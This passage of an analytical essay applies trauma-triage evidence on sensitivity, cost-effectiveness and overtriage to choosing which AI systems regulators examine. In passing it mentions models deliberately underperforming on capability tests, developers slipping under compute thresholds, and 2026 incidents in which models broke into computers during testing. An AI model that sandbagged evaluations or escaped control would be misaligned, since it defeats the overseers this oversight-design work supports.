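| 99.8% | 2.5% | 8,904 | 88,906 | £77,477 |

The body that advises the English health service on value for money usually accepts costs of up to £20,000 per QALY, and sometimes £30,000. At £20,000 the best choice is the first tool in the table, which initially sends 72% of seriously injured patients to the wrong hospital. At £30,000 it is the tool with 87.5% sensitivity. This modest increase in what the health service will pay favours a much more sensitive tool partly because the tools differ so little in their benefit per patient. The gap between the best and worst is 0.016 QALYs per patient, or about six days of healthy life.

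An earlier American model, the only other one that Pollard and colleagues knew of, led to the same conclusion. It used records of 79,937 injured adults in six western regions and counted anything under $100,000 per QALY as good value. Existing practice met that threshold, at $88,000 per QALY compared with a less sensitive approach. A strategy with 98.6% sensitivity and 17.1% specificity would have cost about $1.3 million per QALY, saving 3.7 more lives a year in a trauma system for $8.78 million. Hospital costs explain much of this. In a separate study of 301,214 patients, Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues estimated that care in a top-level trauma center cost $5,590 more per episode than in an ordinary hospital, after adjusting for differences between patients.

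These findings conflict with the American targets less directly than they seem to. The targets describe a rule with 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity, which nobody has. The economists priced existing rules, and the expensive American strategy falls far short of 65% specificity. They showed that trying to meet the undertriage target with today's criteria is poor value, but a rule that met both targets might well be worth having.

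The rest of the disagreement is about what goes into B and C:

- **Who benefits.** Pollard and colleagues assumed that only patients with an Injury Severity Score above 15 gain from a trauma center. If patients scoring 9 to 15 gain even a quarter as much, the most sensitive tool becomes the best choice at £30,000 per QALY. Nobody knows whether they do.
- **Whether a miss can be put right.** In the English model about a third of the patients whom the tool misses get a transfer later and then receive the full benefit. That lowers the value of getting it right the first time, probably by too much, since the delay itself may do harm.
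- **How good the alternative is.** *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* gives the inclusive design of English trauma networks as a further reason to favor specificity. The local hospitals in these networks treat injured patients too.
- **What a needless admission costs.** The English model used the official payments to trauma centers. With those payments set to zero, the 87.5% tool would win even at £20,000.

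Fuller and colleagues found that English ambulance crews achieve 46.7% sensitivity and 94.5% specificity, which they describe as consistent with cost-effective triage. These figures fit the £20,000 answer much better than the £30,000 one. The crews probably didn't aim for this balance. *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a review of British and international triage tools, found none with a stated target for balancing sensitivity and specificity.

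An AI overseer could at least write down its ratio of B to C. Of the items on that list, whether a miss can be corrected is the most likely to differ for AI. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, which is something like a late transfer, but it can't take back weights it has published. This suggests, as an untested inference, that a model due for open release should have a lower threshold than an equally capable one that stays behind a paid service.

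### When needless scrutiny causes misses

So far C has meant wasted money and time. Trauma surgeons have argued that overtriage can also kill, because patients with minor injuries may fill the beds and occupy the surgeons while a critical patient waits.

The best-known evidence comes from bombings. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings*, reviewed 220 incidents and reported that overtriage closely tracked deaths among the critically injured. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, then compiled figures for ten bombings or groups of bombings. Overtriage here is the share of patients sent for immediate care who were not critical, which is an unusual choice of denominator. It ranged from 8% to 80%, with an average of 53%. Between 0% and 37% of the critically injured survivors later died, 12.6% overall. The correlation between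 overtriage and this death rate was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

The correlation of 0.92 is based on only 37 deaths, and three of the ten incidents had a single death each. One of these was the 1973 bombing at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where one of the four critically injured survivors later died, giving a death rate of 25%. If that person had lived, the correlation would fall to 0.63.

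Location may also have raised both overtriage and death rates. The two incidents with the highest death rates, in Beirut and in Cu Chi, Vietnam, happened in isolated places. Rescuers had to evacuate nearly everyone over long distances, so overtriage was high, and treatment came late, so more people died. In Beirut, six of the seven late deaths were among people whom rescuers reached more than six hours after the blast. Frykberg acknowledges this. Location can't fully explain the correlation, though, because it is still about 0.90 without these two incidents. That figure is weak evidence too, since it rests on only eight data points.

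Simulations can, in principle, separate these causes. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) found that more overtriage went with more deaths, fewer deaths or no clear pattern, depending on why it had risen. If it rises because the people sorting patients have become more cautious, for example, they also miss fewer critical patients. The number of critical patients relative to the staff and rooms available to treat them mattered more in every scenario. Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, including Frykberg, defended the link between overtriage and higher mortality in a reply with the same main title.

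*How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?* (2005) used a computer model of an American trauma center's disaster plan, with simulated casualties based on 223 patients from 22 bombings. With the staff immediately on hand, the hospital could give proper care to 4.6 critical patients an hour. Overtriage of 50% cut this to 3.8, and overtriage of 75% cut it to 2.7. If these percentages follow Frykberg's definition of overtriage, each overtriaged patient used between a fifth and a quarter as much capacity as a critical one.

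A surgeon can often see within minutes that a patient is fine, but examiners who find nothing wrong with an AI system may have to keep looking before they can say it is harmless. If harmless systems take as long to examine as dangerous ones, needless scrutiny would reduce capacity considerably more than it does in the hospital model.

Needless examinations lengthen the wait for necessary ones. In the simplest textbook queue, with one examiner and cases arriving at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of an examination, where u is the fraction of time the examiner is busy. If an examination takes a month on average and the examiner is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four months. If the number of cases rises by one-eighth, the examiner is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to nine months. A dangerous system already in use can cause harm during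 that wait, even though the rule correctly selected it.

### A fixed number of examiners

In July 2026, days before the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a full examination takes six people three months. Thirty-six people could then complete 24 a year.

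Suppose the hypothetical overseer of 1,000 systems, 40 of which need scrutiny, has capacity for those 24 examinations, and the unit examines selected systems in random order. The table compares selecting every system, the existing rule, and a stricter rule with 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Policy | Systems selected | Selected systems that need scrutiny | Found in a year with 24 examinations |
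|---|---|---|---|
| Select everything | 1,000 | 40 | About 1 |
| Existing rule (75% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 126 | 30 | About 6 |
| Stricter rule (50% sensitivity, 98% specificity) | 39 | 20 | About 12 |

If there were unlimited examiners, the policy of selecting every system would rank first and the stricter rule last, but with 24 examinations the order reverses. A designer who reports only the undertriage of the rule itself would rank the policies backwards, because selecting every system produces no undertriage on paper, even though examiners find only one dangerous system a year under that policy.

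Taking cases in order of risk would narrow the gap, if the overseer can rank them. The Commission's real list is also probably much shorter than 1,000 models, so 36 people may be able to review the most important ones properly. But the same staff may also have to handle emergencies at unpredictable times.

*‘Endless variation on a theme’* reports that several British ambulance services, including London's, revised their triage tools during the COVID-19 pandemic to keep trauma centers from being overwhelmed, and kept the new versions afterwards. The review takes this as a sign that the tools worked well enough. That is a generous reading, because a service can also keep a rule when nobody has checked whether it works.

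### If one miss could be catastrophic

The threshold formula also provides the best argument for examining every system without this weighing. As B grows, the threshold approaches zero. If a missed system could help someone start a pandemic, or could escape its developer's control, the harm might be a million times the cost of an examination, and the threshold would be about one in a million. No criterion or expert can show that a new system's chance of being dangerous is that low, because even a rule that clears a system has a far greater than one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

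One argument for examining every AI system, instead of sorting them first, is that trauma care's experience seems to offer little guidance for AI oversight. Its economists were weighing about six days of healthy life per patient, and a hospital can often correct a miss by sending for an ambulance, whereas some AI disasters would be irreversible and would harm people who had no say in the matter.

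C already includes the burden on developers and users, so that burden doesn't defeat this argument. Companies do pay for staff and lose time, and users wait for products that might have helped them. But if B is 1,000 times C, examining the 874 systems that the rule didn't select gains 10,000C and wastes only 864C.

The burden matters more when someone asserts a ratio of 1,000 without demonstrating it. A program that sorts CVs can do real damage, but it can't start a pandemic, so the catastrophic figure applies to only a minority of systems. Even for those, B depends on what an examination would find. If the harm from a disaster would be a million times C but examiners would catch only one such danger in a thousand, B is about 1,000 times C. Heavy costs might also push developers to keep models in-house, where it is disputed whether the EU's law applies.

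Fixed capacity is a much stronger objection. When every examiner is busy, taking on one system means giving up another, so a needless examination also allows whatever harm the displaced examination would have prevented. That loss grows with B. If all systems could do equal harm, multiplying the harm by a thousand wouldn't change the right decision, which is to examine the 24 systems most likely to need scrutiny. The size of the harm affects the choice only when it differs between systems. A system with a 1% chance of needing scrutiny and a benefit of 1,000 should go ahead of one with a 20% chance and a benefit of 20, because its expected benefit is 10 rather than 4.

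Catastrophic stakes are therefore a reason to hire more examiners. In the hospital model, calling in everyone under the full disaster plan raised capacity from 4.6 to 7.1 critical patients an hour, a larger change than the reduction caused by 50% overtriage. But more money won't close the whole gap quickly. At the hypothetical rate of 24 systems a year for a team of 36 people, examining 1,000 systems would take about 42 years.

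The overseer could instead spread the same people across all the systems, giving each about nine working days of one person's time instead of 375. The result depends on how much a short examination finds. If it catches a tenth of what a full one would, the overseer finds 4 of the 40 dangerous systems in a year, fewer than with either of the selective rules. If it catches a third, the overseer finds 13, slightly more than with the stricter rule.

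Evidence on how far reviewers can spread their attention before their work suffers is mixed and comes from other settings. The simulated auditor of language model decisions caught bias about as well when it had time for fewer reviews, but it skipped cases rather than rushing through them. *Increase in patient mortality at 10 days associated with emergency department overcrowding* gives more cause for worry. It compared crowded and uncrowded shifts at one hospital, with more than 30,000 visits in each group. Patients who arrived on crowded shifts were 34% more likely to die in the hospital within ten days (0.42% against 0.31%). The crowded shifts also had more urgent cases, which may explain some of the difference, though mortality was higher within triage categories too.

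A short look at every system can serve as the screening test in Pauker and Kassirer's scheme, with full examinations reserved for systems that look worrying. This takes the catastrophic argument into account, because no system goes entirely unexamined, and it leaves most of the examiners' time for the systems most likely to be dangerous. The overseer would need to know how often a short look misses something that a full examination would find, and could measure this by giving both to a random sample of systems.

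## Choosing the criteria that trigger scrutiny automatically

A mandatory criterion sends a case to the higher level without anyone weighing that case, so the weighing has to happen earlier, when a designer picks the criterion. An overseer with room for a few dozen full examinations a year can lose most of them to one bad choice. Five requirements follow from the job the criterion does:

1. The sorter can see it early, while scrutiny can still change the outcome.
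2. Someone other than the party under scrutiny can check it.
3. Two people looking at the same case would agree on whether the case meets it.
4. The party under scrutiny can't easily avoid it while remaining just as dangerous.
5. It is specific enough that a positive result justifies the cost of scrutiny.

The American field triage guideline shows why the third matters. Under an older version, patients went to a trauma center if freeing them from a vehicle took more than 20 minutes. The 2006 revision dropped this criterion, partly because the definition of prolonged extrication varied between studies. In 2021, after a review found that needing extrication at all predicted serious injury, the expert panel restored the criterion without a time limit, so crews no longer have to time the extrication.

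Trauma care is little help with the fourth requirement, because patients don't manipulate their blood pressure to avoid being sent to a trauma center. A criterion for AI has to work even when developers know what it is and could design their systems to avoid meeting it.

### How the 2021 panel chose its criteria

Newgard and colleagues describe how the panel judged criteria, mainly by two statistics. The positive likelihood ratio is

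sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

which is how many times more common a sign is among seriously injured patients than among the rest. In a pooled analysis of 17 studies, systolic blood pressure below 90 mm Hg had a sensitivity of 19% and a specificity of 95%. So 19% of seriously injured patients have it, and so do 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.19/0.05, or 3.8.

Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. If 4% of patients are seriously injured, the odds before the test are 4 to 96, or 0.042. Multiplying by 3.8 gives 0.158, which is a probability of about 14%. Low blood pressure therefore raises the chance of serious injury from 4% to 14%, which is useful to know, although most patients with low blood pressure are not seriously injured.

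The previous panel, in 2011, required that at least 20% of the patients who met a new criterion turn out to be seriously injured. That share depends on how common serious injury is among the patients studied. Low blood pressure meets the 20% threshold only where more than about 6% of patients are seriously injured, so it could pass in one study and fail in another. Using the likelihood ratio reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because sensitivity and specificity also vary with the mix of patients. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* found higher sensitivity and lower specificity among patients aged 16 to 65 and those with penetrating wounds.

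The second statistic is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A designer could set the blood pressure threshold at 80, 90 or 110. Each threshold gives one sensitivity and one rate of false alarms, and plotting these pairs for every possible threshold traces the curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen seriously injured patient has a worse reading than a randomly chosen patient without serious injuries. An area of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The panel had an area of 0.67 for low blood pressure.

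To add a criterion, the panel wanted a likelihood ratio of at least 2 or an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.60. It would remove a criterion if there was no evidence for it, or if several studies, not just one, found a ratio between 1.0 and 1.5 or an area between 0.50 and 0.55.

These cut-offs should not be copied into AI oversight, because the right one depends on the stakes. Under the threshold formula, with B the net benefit of needed scrutiny and C the cost of needless scrutiny, a positive result justifies scrutiny when

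likelihood ratio > (C / B) / (odds before the test)

If 4% of AI systems need scrutiny and B is 5 times C, the ratio has to exceed 4.8, so a sign as good as low blood pressure would not qualify. If B is 20 times C, the ratio only has to exceed 1.2. If the number of examiners is fixed, the required ratio is higher still.

The panel also considered ease of use and had comments from 3,958 ambulance staff. It replaced a cut-off on the full Glasgow Coma Scale with "unable to follow commands", because 12 head-to-head studies had found only a small difference in accuracy. It added a measure of shock, heart rate divided by blood pressure, but worded it so that crews only need to notice whether heart rate is higher than blood pressure. It left out the children's version, which adjusts for age, because it was too cumbersome.

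The panel also did not follow its own statistics mechanically. Motorcycle crashes had a ratio of only between 1.0 and 1.2, but that came from one study, so the panel kept the criterion and extended it to horses and other transport. Suspected pelvic fracture predicted poorly when crews judged it at the scene, but the ratio was 6.2 when hospital records confirmed a fracture. The panel kept the criterion, hoping that training would make crews' judgments more accurate. This is a warning for AI oversight, because a criterion is only as good as the version of it that the sorter can observe.

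### Why good criteria still miss most cases

Checking for a blood pressure below 90 misses 81% of seriously injured patients. The other vital signs are similar. An abnormal breathing rate, for example, wrongly flags only 4% of patients without serious injuries but misses 87% of those with them. Any of these signs is a good reason to send a patient to a trauma center, but normal readings don't justify sending the patient elsewhere.

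Flagging a case when it meets any one of several such criteria catches more serious cases, but each added criterion lowers specificity somewhat. Ten unrelated criteria, each as accurate as low blood pressure, would catch 88% of serious cases and raise a false alarm for 40% of the others. The gain is smaller in practice because real criteria overlap. For example, a patient who is bleeding badly is often also unconscious. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* reports how accuracy changed at a Korean trauma center as researchers added groups of criteria. The likelihood ratios are calculated from its figures.

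| Criteria in use | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 38.0% | 90.7% | 4.1 |
| Vital signs and injuries | 46.3% | 83.0% | 2.7 |
| Vital signs, injuries and how the injury happened | 70.0% | 64.4% | 2.0 |

The middle row matches the American panel's finding that vital signs and injuries together identify fewer than half of seriously injured patients. Results elsewhere are similar. In Fuller and colleagues' data from England, the mandatory steps of four ambulance services' tools identified 32% to 56% of major trauma cases. In Sweden, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* found that vital signs alone had a sensitivity of 44.8% and a specificity of 93.3%.

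Norway is a partial exception. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* (2026) found that vital signs alone identified 206 of 384 severely injured patients (54%). But patients at the regional trauma center it studied were already a selected group, and 458 patients without severe injuries met the same criteria.

The Norwegian data also show how to judge whether to add a criterion to an existing list. The plan includes a group of criteria called "patient factors" that cannot trigger a trauma team call on its own. If it could, the team would have seen 33 more severely injured patients and 223 more patients who didn't need it. That is about seven needless calls for each additional severely injured patient, which is justified if B is more than about seven times C. Among patients the other criteria had not flagged, the group's likelihood ratio was 2.2, which is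 above the American threshold. What a criterion adds to the list matters more than how well it performs alone, and a designer of AI criteria would need to ask for both numbers.

### Candidate criteria for AI systems

The entries below are judgments, because nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for any AI criterion. There is no settled reference standard to measure one against.

| Candidate | When the sorter can know it | Can an outsider check it? | Main way to dispute or evade it | Specificity |
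|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through computing providers | Getting the same ability from less training | Falling as more models cross any fixed line |
| Area of use | Before release | Mostly, from contracts and marketing | Describing the product differently | Low |
| Number of users | After release | Partly | Arguing over who counts as a user | Low |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Only with access to the model | Doing badly on the test on purpose | Probably high for a well-made test |
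| Degree of autonomy | When someone connects the model to tools | Only with access to the setup | Adding a human who approves everything | Unknown |
| Reported incident | After the event | Sometimes, through the victim | Not reporting it | Probably high |

**Area of use** is a good trigger for software built for one purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that for risks such as discrimination in hiring or education, the type of application should determine which systems get scrutiny, because the harm comes from how people use the model. This criterion works badly for general-purpose models, which have no single area of use. It also catches low-risk systems, which is why the EU's list of high-risk uses needs exemptions.

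**The number of users** mostly measures how many people a failure would reach. In the threshold formula, it raises B more than it raises the probability that something is wrong. It is therefore a reasonable trigger for harms that grow with reach, and the EU uses one for online platforms, set at 45 million monthly users. It is nearly useless for a model that one person could use to attack a power grid. The trigger also needs careful wording. EU data protection law requires an assessment when someone processes data "on a large scale", and Heim and Koessler note that member states have set different thresholds for this.

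**Measured capability** is the closest of the six to danger itself, short of an incident, but passing a test is more informative than failing one. If a model completes a realistic attack in a test, there is little doubt that it can do so. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, the developer may have trained it to fail, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Heim and Koessler raise all of these possibilities, and add that a developer can choose which tests to run. A strong result is therefore a good mandatory criterion for including a model, but a poor one is weak grounds for excluding it. Test results also come too late to affect how the developer trains the model.

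It is hard to agree on a system's degree of **autonomy**. As the panel did with extrication, a designer can instead ask about something visible, such as whether the system can run code, spend money or reach outside computers without a person approving each step. The answer still depends on how the system is set up. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a modest model can become a powerful agent when the company that trained it or someone else gives it tools and a lasting memory.

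### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the only candidate criterion that anyone can know before the model exists, and Heim and Koessler based much of their case on this. When they wrote in 2024, one model available in the EU had been officially reported to exceed 10²⁵ operations, and none had been reported to exceed 10²⁶.

They argue that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm. A developer can calculate in advance how much compute a model will need from its design and the amount of data. Heavy use of compute is also hard to hide. One Nvidia A100 processor running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching 10²⁵ in that time takes about 53,000 of them. The companies that rent out such processors can confirm the usage without seeing the model. A threshold also spares small firms, because they estimate that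 a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million. And a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold, using the same methods, ends up with a weaker model.

They did not claim that compute measures danger. Compute correlates with a model's average error in training, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each correlation is loose. They therefore wanted the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also says that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

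The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in the same year that even this limited role was a mistake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked what the thresholds are for.

That reply addresses overtriage, since a needless notification is a small burden and a later test can release a harmless model. It doesn't address undertriage. If later tests are run only on the models that a first filter catches, the dangerous models it misses are never tested. If a compute threshold catches 75% of dangerous models and later tests catch 90% of those, the process catches 67.5% overall, and better tests can never raise this above 75%. Under trauma criteria, by contrast, meeting any one criterion is enough,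 so a patient with normal blood pressure can still qualify because of an injury. Compute is much safer as one of several triggers than as a filter applied before all the others.

Since 2024, the question of how much a training-compute threshold misses has become more serious, mainly because of inference-time compute, the computing a model does when someone uses it. A model can reason at length before answering, or produce many answers and pick the best. Heim and Koessler thought improvements made after the main training run could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they did not expect these improvements to let a model skip whole generations. Ansari uses illustrative figures, not measurements, to describe an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that does more work at the time of use.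 That 100-fold reduction would be enough to put a model well below the EU's threshold.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) agrees that extra computing during use (inference) could lift a model below the threshold to the level of those above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". But it expects the gains to level off unless researchers put in substantial work. A model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. Counting inference toward the threshold would not easily solve the problem, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model.

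Distillation is the other way to stay under the compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this alongside reusing existing models, and puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original training compute. The large model would probably have crossed the threshold itself, so an overseer may at least know that the ability exists. But the small model may belong to someone else, who has never notified anybody. The EU's law partly addresses this by suggesting that the compute used to generate synthetic training data should count toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, for simplicity, but the law's approach has held up better.

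A single threshold may also be wrong for whole categories of model. The panel had this problem with older patients, for whom a blood pressure threshold of below 90 has a sensitivity of only 4% to 5%. Raising the threshold to 110 increases sensitivity to between 13% and 29%. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, similarly set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this lower threshold. Specialized biological tools need roughly 100 times less compute than general models, so a low threshold could cover a great many laboratories, and there was little evidence that compute predicts what those tools can do.

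A fixed compute threshold misses some dangerous models and captures a growing number of ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It left out obscure models and did not count later versions of the same model separately, so an overseer who must count every version would have a longer list.

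At the hypothetical rate of 24 full examinations a year, examining 103 models would take over four years, and examining 306 would take nearly thirteen. One solution is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a threshold would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which even a small team could handle.

But a moving threshold that keeps the workload steady can also exempt models that are still dangerous. If last year's largest model could help someone make a weapon, a model of the same size is no safer this year because a rival has built a bigger one. It should be considered safer only if defenses have improved or examiners have learned that models of that size are harmless. A sensible overseer would use the moving threshold to decide which models get a full examination, and keep a lower, fixed threshold for notification, which requires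 far fewer resources.

Without access to the records, compute is also harder to determine than the 2024 argument assumed. Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had crossed 10²⁵ operations by about mid-2025. It rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it could not rule out that another 22 models had crossed the line too. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use this method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also reflect the computation they do while answering. As with the pelvic fractures, the overseer has only an estimate of the real criterion. An overseer who wants to rely on compute needs the legal power to see the computing provider's records.

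### Incidents, and models that nobody has released

Trauma triage sorts patients who have already had an accident. Most AI criteria try to identify systems before any incident has happened, which is harder. Triggering scrutiny after an incident means acting later, but with much better evidence.

The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 are useful for comparing possible criteria. In one of them, the model with the broadest confirmed role was an internal research model with no customers and no declared area of use, so criteria based on either would have missed it. A compute threshold could have caught it during training, but only under a law that covers unreleased models, and whether the EU's law does is disputed. A test of hacking ability would probably have flagged it, but in that case the danger came from the test itself.

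Triggers tied to release are therefore weak whatever the threshold, because they rest on the assumption that a model can't do harm before release. That was reasonable when a model under test could only produce text for its testers to read, but an agent that can run code on a machine that can reach the internet could do harm during testing.

The trigger could apply earlier, when a developer first lets a new model act on a computer that could reach the outside world, by design or by mistake. Developers run such tests constantly, so a trigger on every test would overwhelm the examiners. Limiting it to the first such use of each new model above a compute threshold would keep the number of examinations manageable. This proposal is an inference from the incidents, and no regulator has tried it.

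The wording of a trigger matters as much for incidents as for extrications. Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident when the developer loses control, but a developer can argue for weeks about whether it lost control or merely misconfigured a test. "The model gained access to a computer that its developer had no permission to use" is much easier to settle, because it requires no finding about harm or about what the model was trying to do. The computer's owner can also report the event. If the model escapes but stays inside the developer's own network, no outside owner can report it, so the overseer depends on the developer's logs and honesty.

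Even a well-worded incident trigger will miss most dangerous systems. Suppose that among the invented overseer's 1,000 systems, 2 of the 40 that need scrutiny have an incident in a given year, and so does 1 of the 960 that don't. The trigger then has a likelihood ratio of 48, higher than almost any criterion in trauma care, but a sensitivity of only 5%. The tourniquet criterion that the American panel added in 2021 is similar. In one study of 306 patients with tourniquets, 92% needed surgery within eight hours, but most seriously injured people never need a tourniquet.

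Using incident reports to trigger scrutiny also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that tests its models hard and examines their behavior carefully will find more incidents than one that does neither. If every report brings in the examiners, they will scrutinize the careful developer and leave the careless one alone. To reduce this problem, the overseer could start with a short inquiry when a developer reports an incident promptly, and go straight to a full examination when an incident comes to light some other way. It could also decline to count an absence of reports as evidence of safety, so that a clean record never exempts a system that another criterion has caught.

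The remaining question is which systems to scrutinize after an incident, since the fault may lie in the test setup and not in the model. Under the field triage guideline, if one passenger has died in a crash, the others in the same compartment should go to a trauma center even if they look fine, because studies found that the death predicts serious injury in the survivors. Similarly, an escape by one model would be a reason to examine the others that the same developer tests in the same environment. The American panel puts the passenger-death criterion in its moderate-risk group, which does not require the highest-level trauma center. The equivalent response for AI would be a short inspection of the shared test environment.

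## How clinicians depart from triage rules, and what follows

A mandatory criterion works only if someone notices that a case meets it and then acts, and in trauma care this often doesn't happen. Researchers in several countries have measured how often staff depart from such criteria, but they disagree about whether hospitals and ambulance services should try to stop it.

### The case for stricter compliance

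The most direct argument for strict rules comes from a study by Tignanelli and colleagues of 51,792 patients at 29 Michigan trauma centers between 2014 and 2016. They could check four of the six minimum criteria then in force for calling the full trauma team. Of the 6,080 patients who met at least one of those four, 2,039 did not get the full team. Staff called it for 82% of patients with a score under 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, but for only 51% of those with low blood pressure. The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because the data record each patient's lowest reading, which may have been a brief dip or have come after staff had decided whether to call the team.

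Of the 2,039 patients who did not get the full team, 728 had an Injury Severity Score above 15, and 30% of those 728 died. Among the other patients who met a criterion, 21% died. Patients at hospitals with above-average compliance also had 20% lower odds of death, after adjustment for age and injuries. Tignanelli and colleagues conclude that following the criteria more strictly will save lives, though they accept that high compliance may simply be a sign of a better hospital.

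The comparison of 30% with 21% is weaker than it looks. Everyone in the first group had severe injuries, while the second group includes many people who did not. A fairer comparison would be with severely injured patients who got the full team. The paper doesn't give their death rate, but its other figures allow an estimate:

- About 2,740 of the patients who met a criterion scored 15 or less. Of these, 1,311 went without the full team and 84 of them died, or 6%.
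- The remaining 1,430 or so got the full team, as did about 2,610 severely injured patients. Together these two groups had 1,057 deaths.
- If 6% of the less severely injured patients died with the team too, then about 37% of the severely injured patients who got the team died.

On that assumption, severely injured patients died more often with the full team than without it. The team probably did no harm, since staff likely called it for the sickest patients. But the death rates do not show that going without the team caused deaths.

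Tignanelli and colleagues also calculated that, with full compliance, the team would have seen the 728 severely injured patients plus 1,311 others, which amounts to about 15 needless calls per hospital per year. Undertriage would have fallen only from roughly 64% to 57% of severely injured patients, because 88% of those who went without the full team met none of the four criteria. Only 4% of the patients who met no criterion died, so Tignanelli and colleagues want hospitals to concentrate on patients who do meet one.

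*Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* (Hønsi, Dehli and colleagues, 2026), a smaller and more recent study, supports the same conclusion. It reviewed 110 severely injured patients treated in Tromsø in 2018 and 2023. Sixteen (15%) arrived without a trauma team waiting, compared with 32% in 2006 and 2007. Ten of the 16 (63%) met a national criterion that should have brought the team. Another four met only criteria that lower the threshold for calling it, and two met none. Hønsi and colleagues infer that rewriting the criteria would achieve little by itself.

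Fifteen of the 16 patients were alive after 30 days, though 16 is too few to conclude much about outcomes. The hospital was also not reluctant to call the team, since 81% of calls were for patients without severe injuries.

A hospital can follow its triage rules almost perfectly and still have a high undertriage rate. Davis, Dirks and colleagues report in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (2017) that a hospital in Fresno, California, followed its activation criteria in 99% of cases. Yet 1,256 of its 2,282 severely injured patients (55%) did not get the full trauma team, nearly always because they met no criterion for it. These patients got a smaller response and died less often than those who got the full team. Fifty-eight of them needed abdominal surgery, and reviewers found an unjustified delay in three of those cases. An inspector who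 looked only at the undertriage rate would have faulted the Fresno staff for following the rules.

### The case for judgment

In England, Fuller and colleagues compared crews' actual decisions with what their checklists would have dictated. Overall, the crews had a sensitivity of 46.7% and a specificity of 94.5%, but performance differed widely between services. The table compares each service's crews with the mandatory criteria they were supposed to follow or, for South Western, with the whole checklist.

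| Ambulance service | Crews' sensitivity | Crews' specificity | Criteria's sensitivity | Criteria's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 68% | 89% | 56% | 85% |
| West Midlands | 48% | 98% | 46% | 88% |
| Yorkshire | 51% | 94% | 52% | 84% |
| South Western | 26% | 98% | 33% | 92% |

Crews in London and the West Midlands did better than their mandatory criteria on both measures, although the comparison is imperfect because Fuller and colleagues applied each checklist to patients from all four services, while each crew saw only its own. The exception was South Western, whose crews sent very few people needlessly but missed three quarters of those with major trauma.

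The crews were better at finding the most urgent cases, identifying 80% of the patients who turned out to need an urgent intervention. Fuller and colleagues warn that pressing crews to follow the checklists more closely "may be counterproductive", and that services must accept some wrong decisions if they want the benefits of judgment. They can't say how the crews achieved their results. Some may have overruled the checklist, some may have used its discretionary steps well, and some may never have looked at it.

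Dutch ambulance nurses departed from their protocol in both directions. *The role of emergency medical service providers in the decision-making process* (van Rein, Sadiqi and colleagues, 2018) studied 11,809 adults rushed to hospital by ambulance in two regions, Central Netherlands and Brabant. Only 36% of the severely injured met the criteria for a top-level trauma center, but the nurses took 78% of them to one in Central Netherlands and 73% in Brabant. About two thirds of the severely injured patients who met none of the criteria were still taken to a top-level center.

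Not all of that was good judgment, since the nurses also took 31% of the other adults to the top-level center in one region and 26% in the other, in some cases presumably because it was the nearest hospital. The downward departures are more impressive. Across the two regions, 433 adults met a criterion for the top-level center but went elsewhere, and only nine of them had severe injuries. For Brabant, though, van Rein and colleagues had to assume that patients sent straight home from the hospital were not severely injured.

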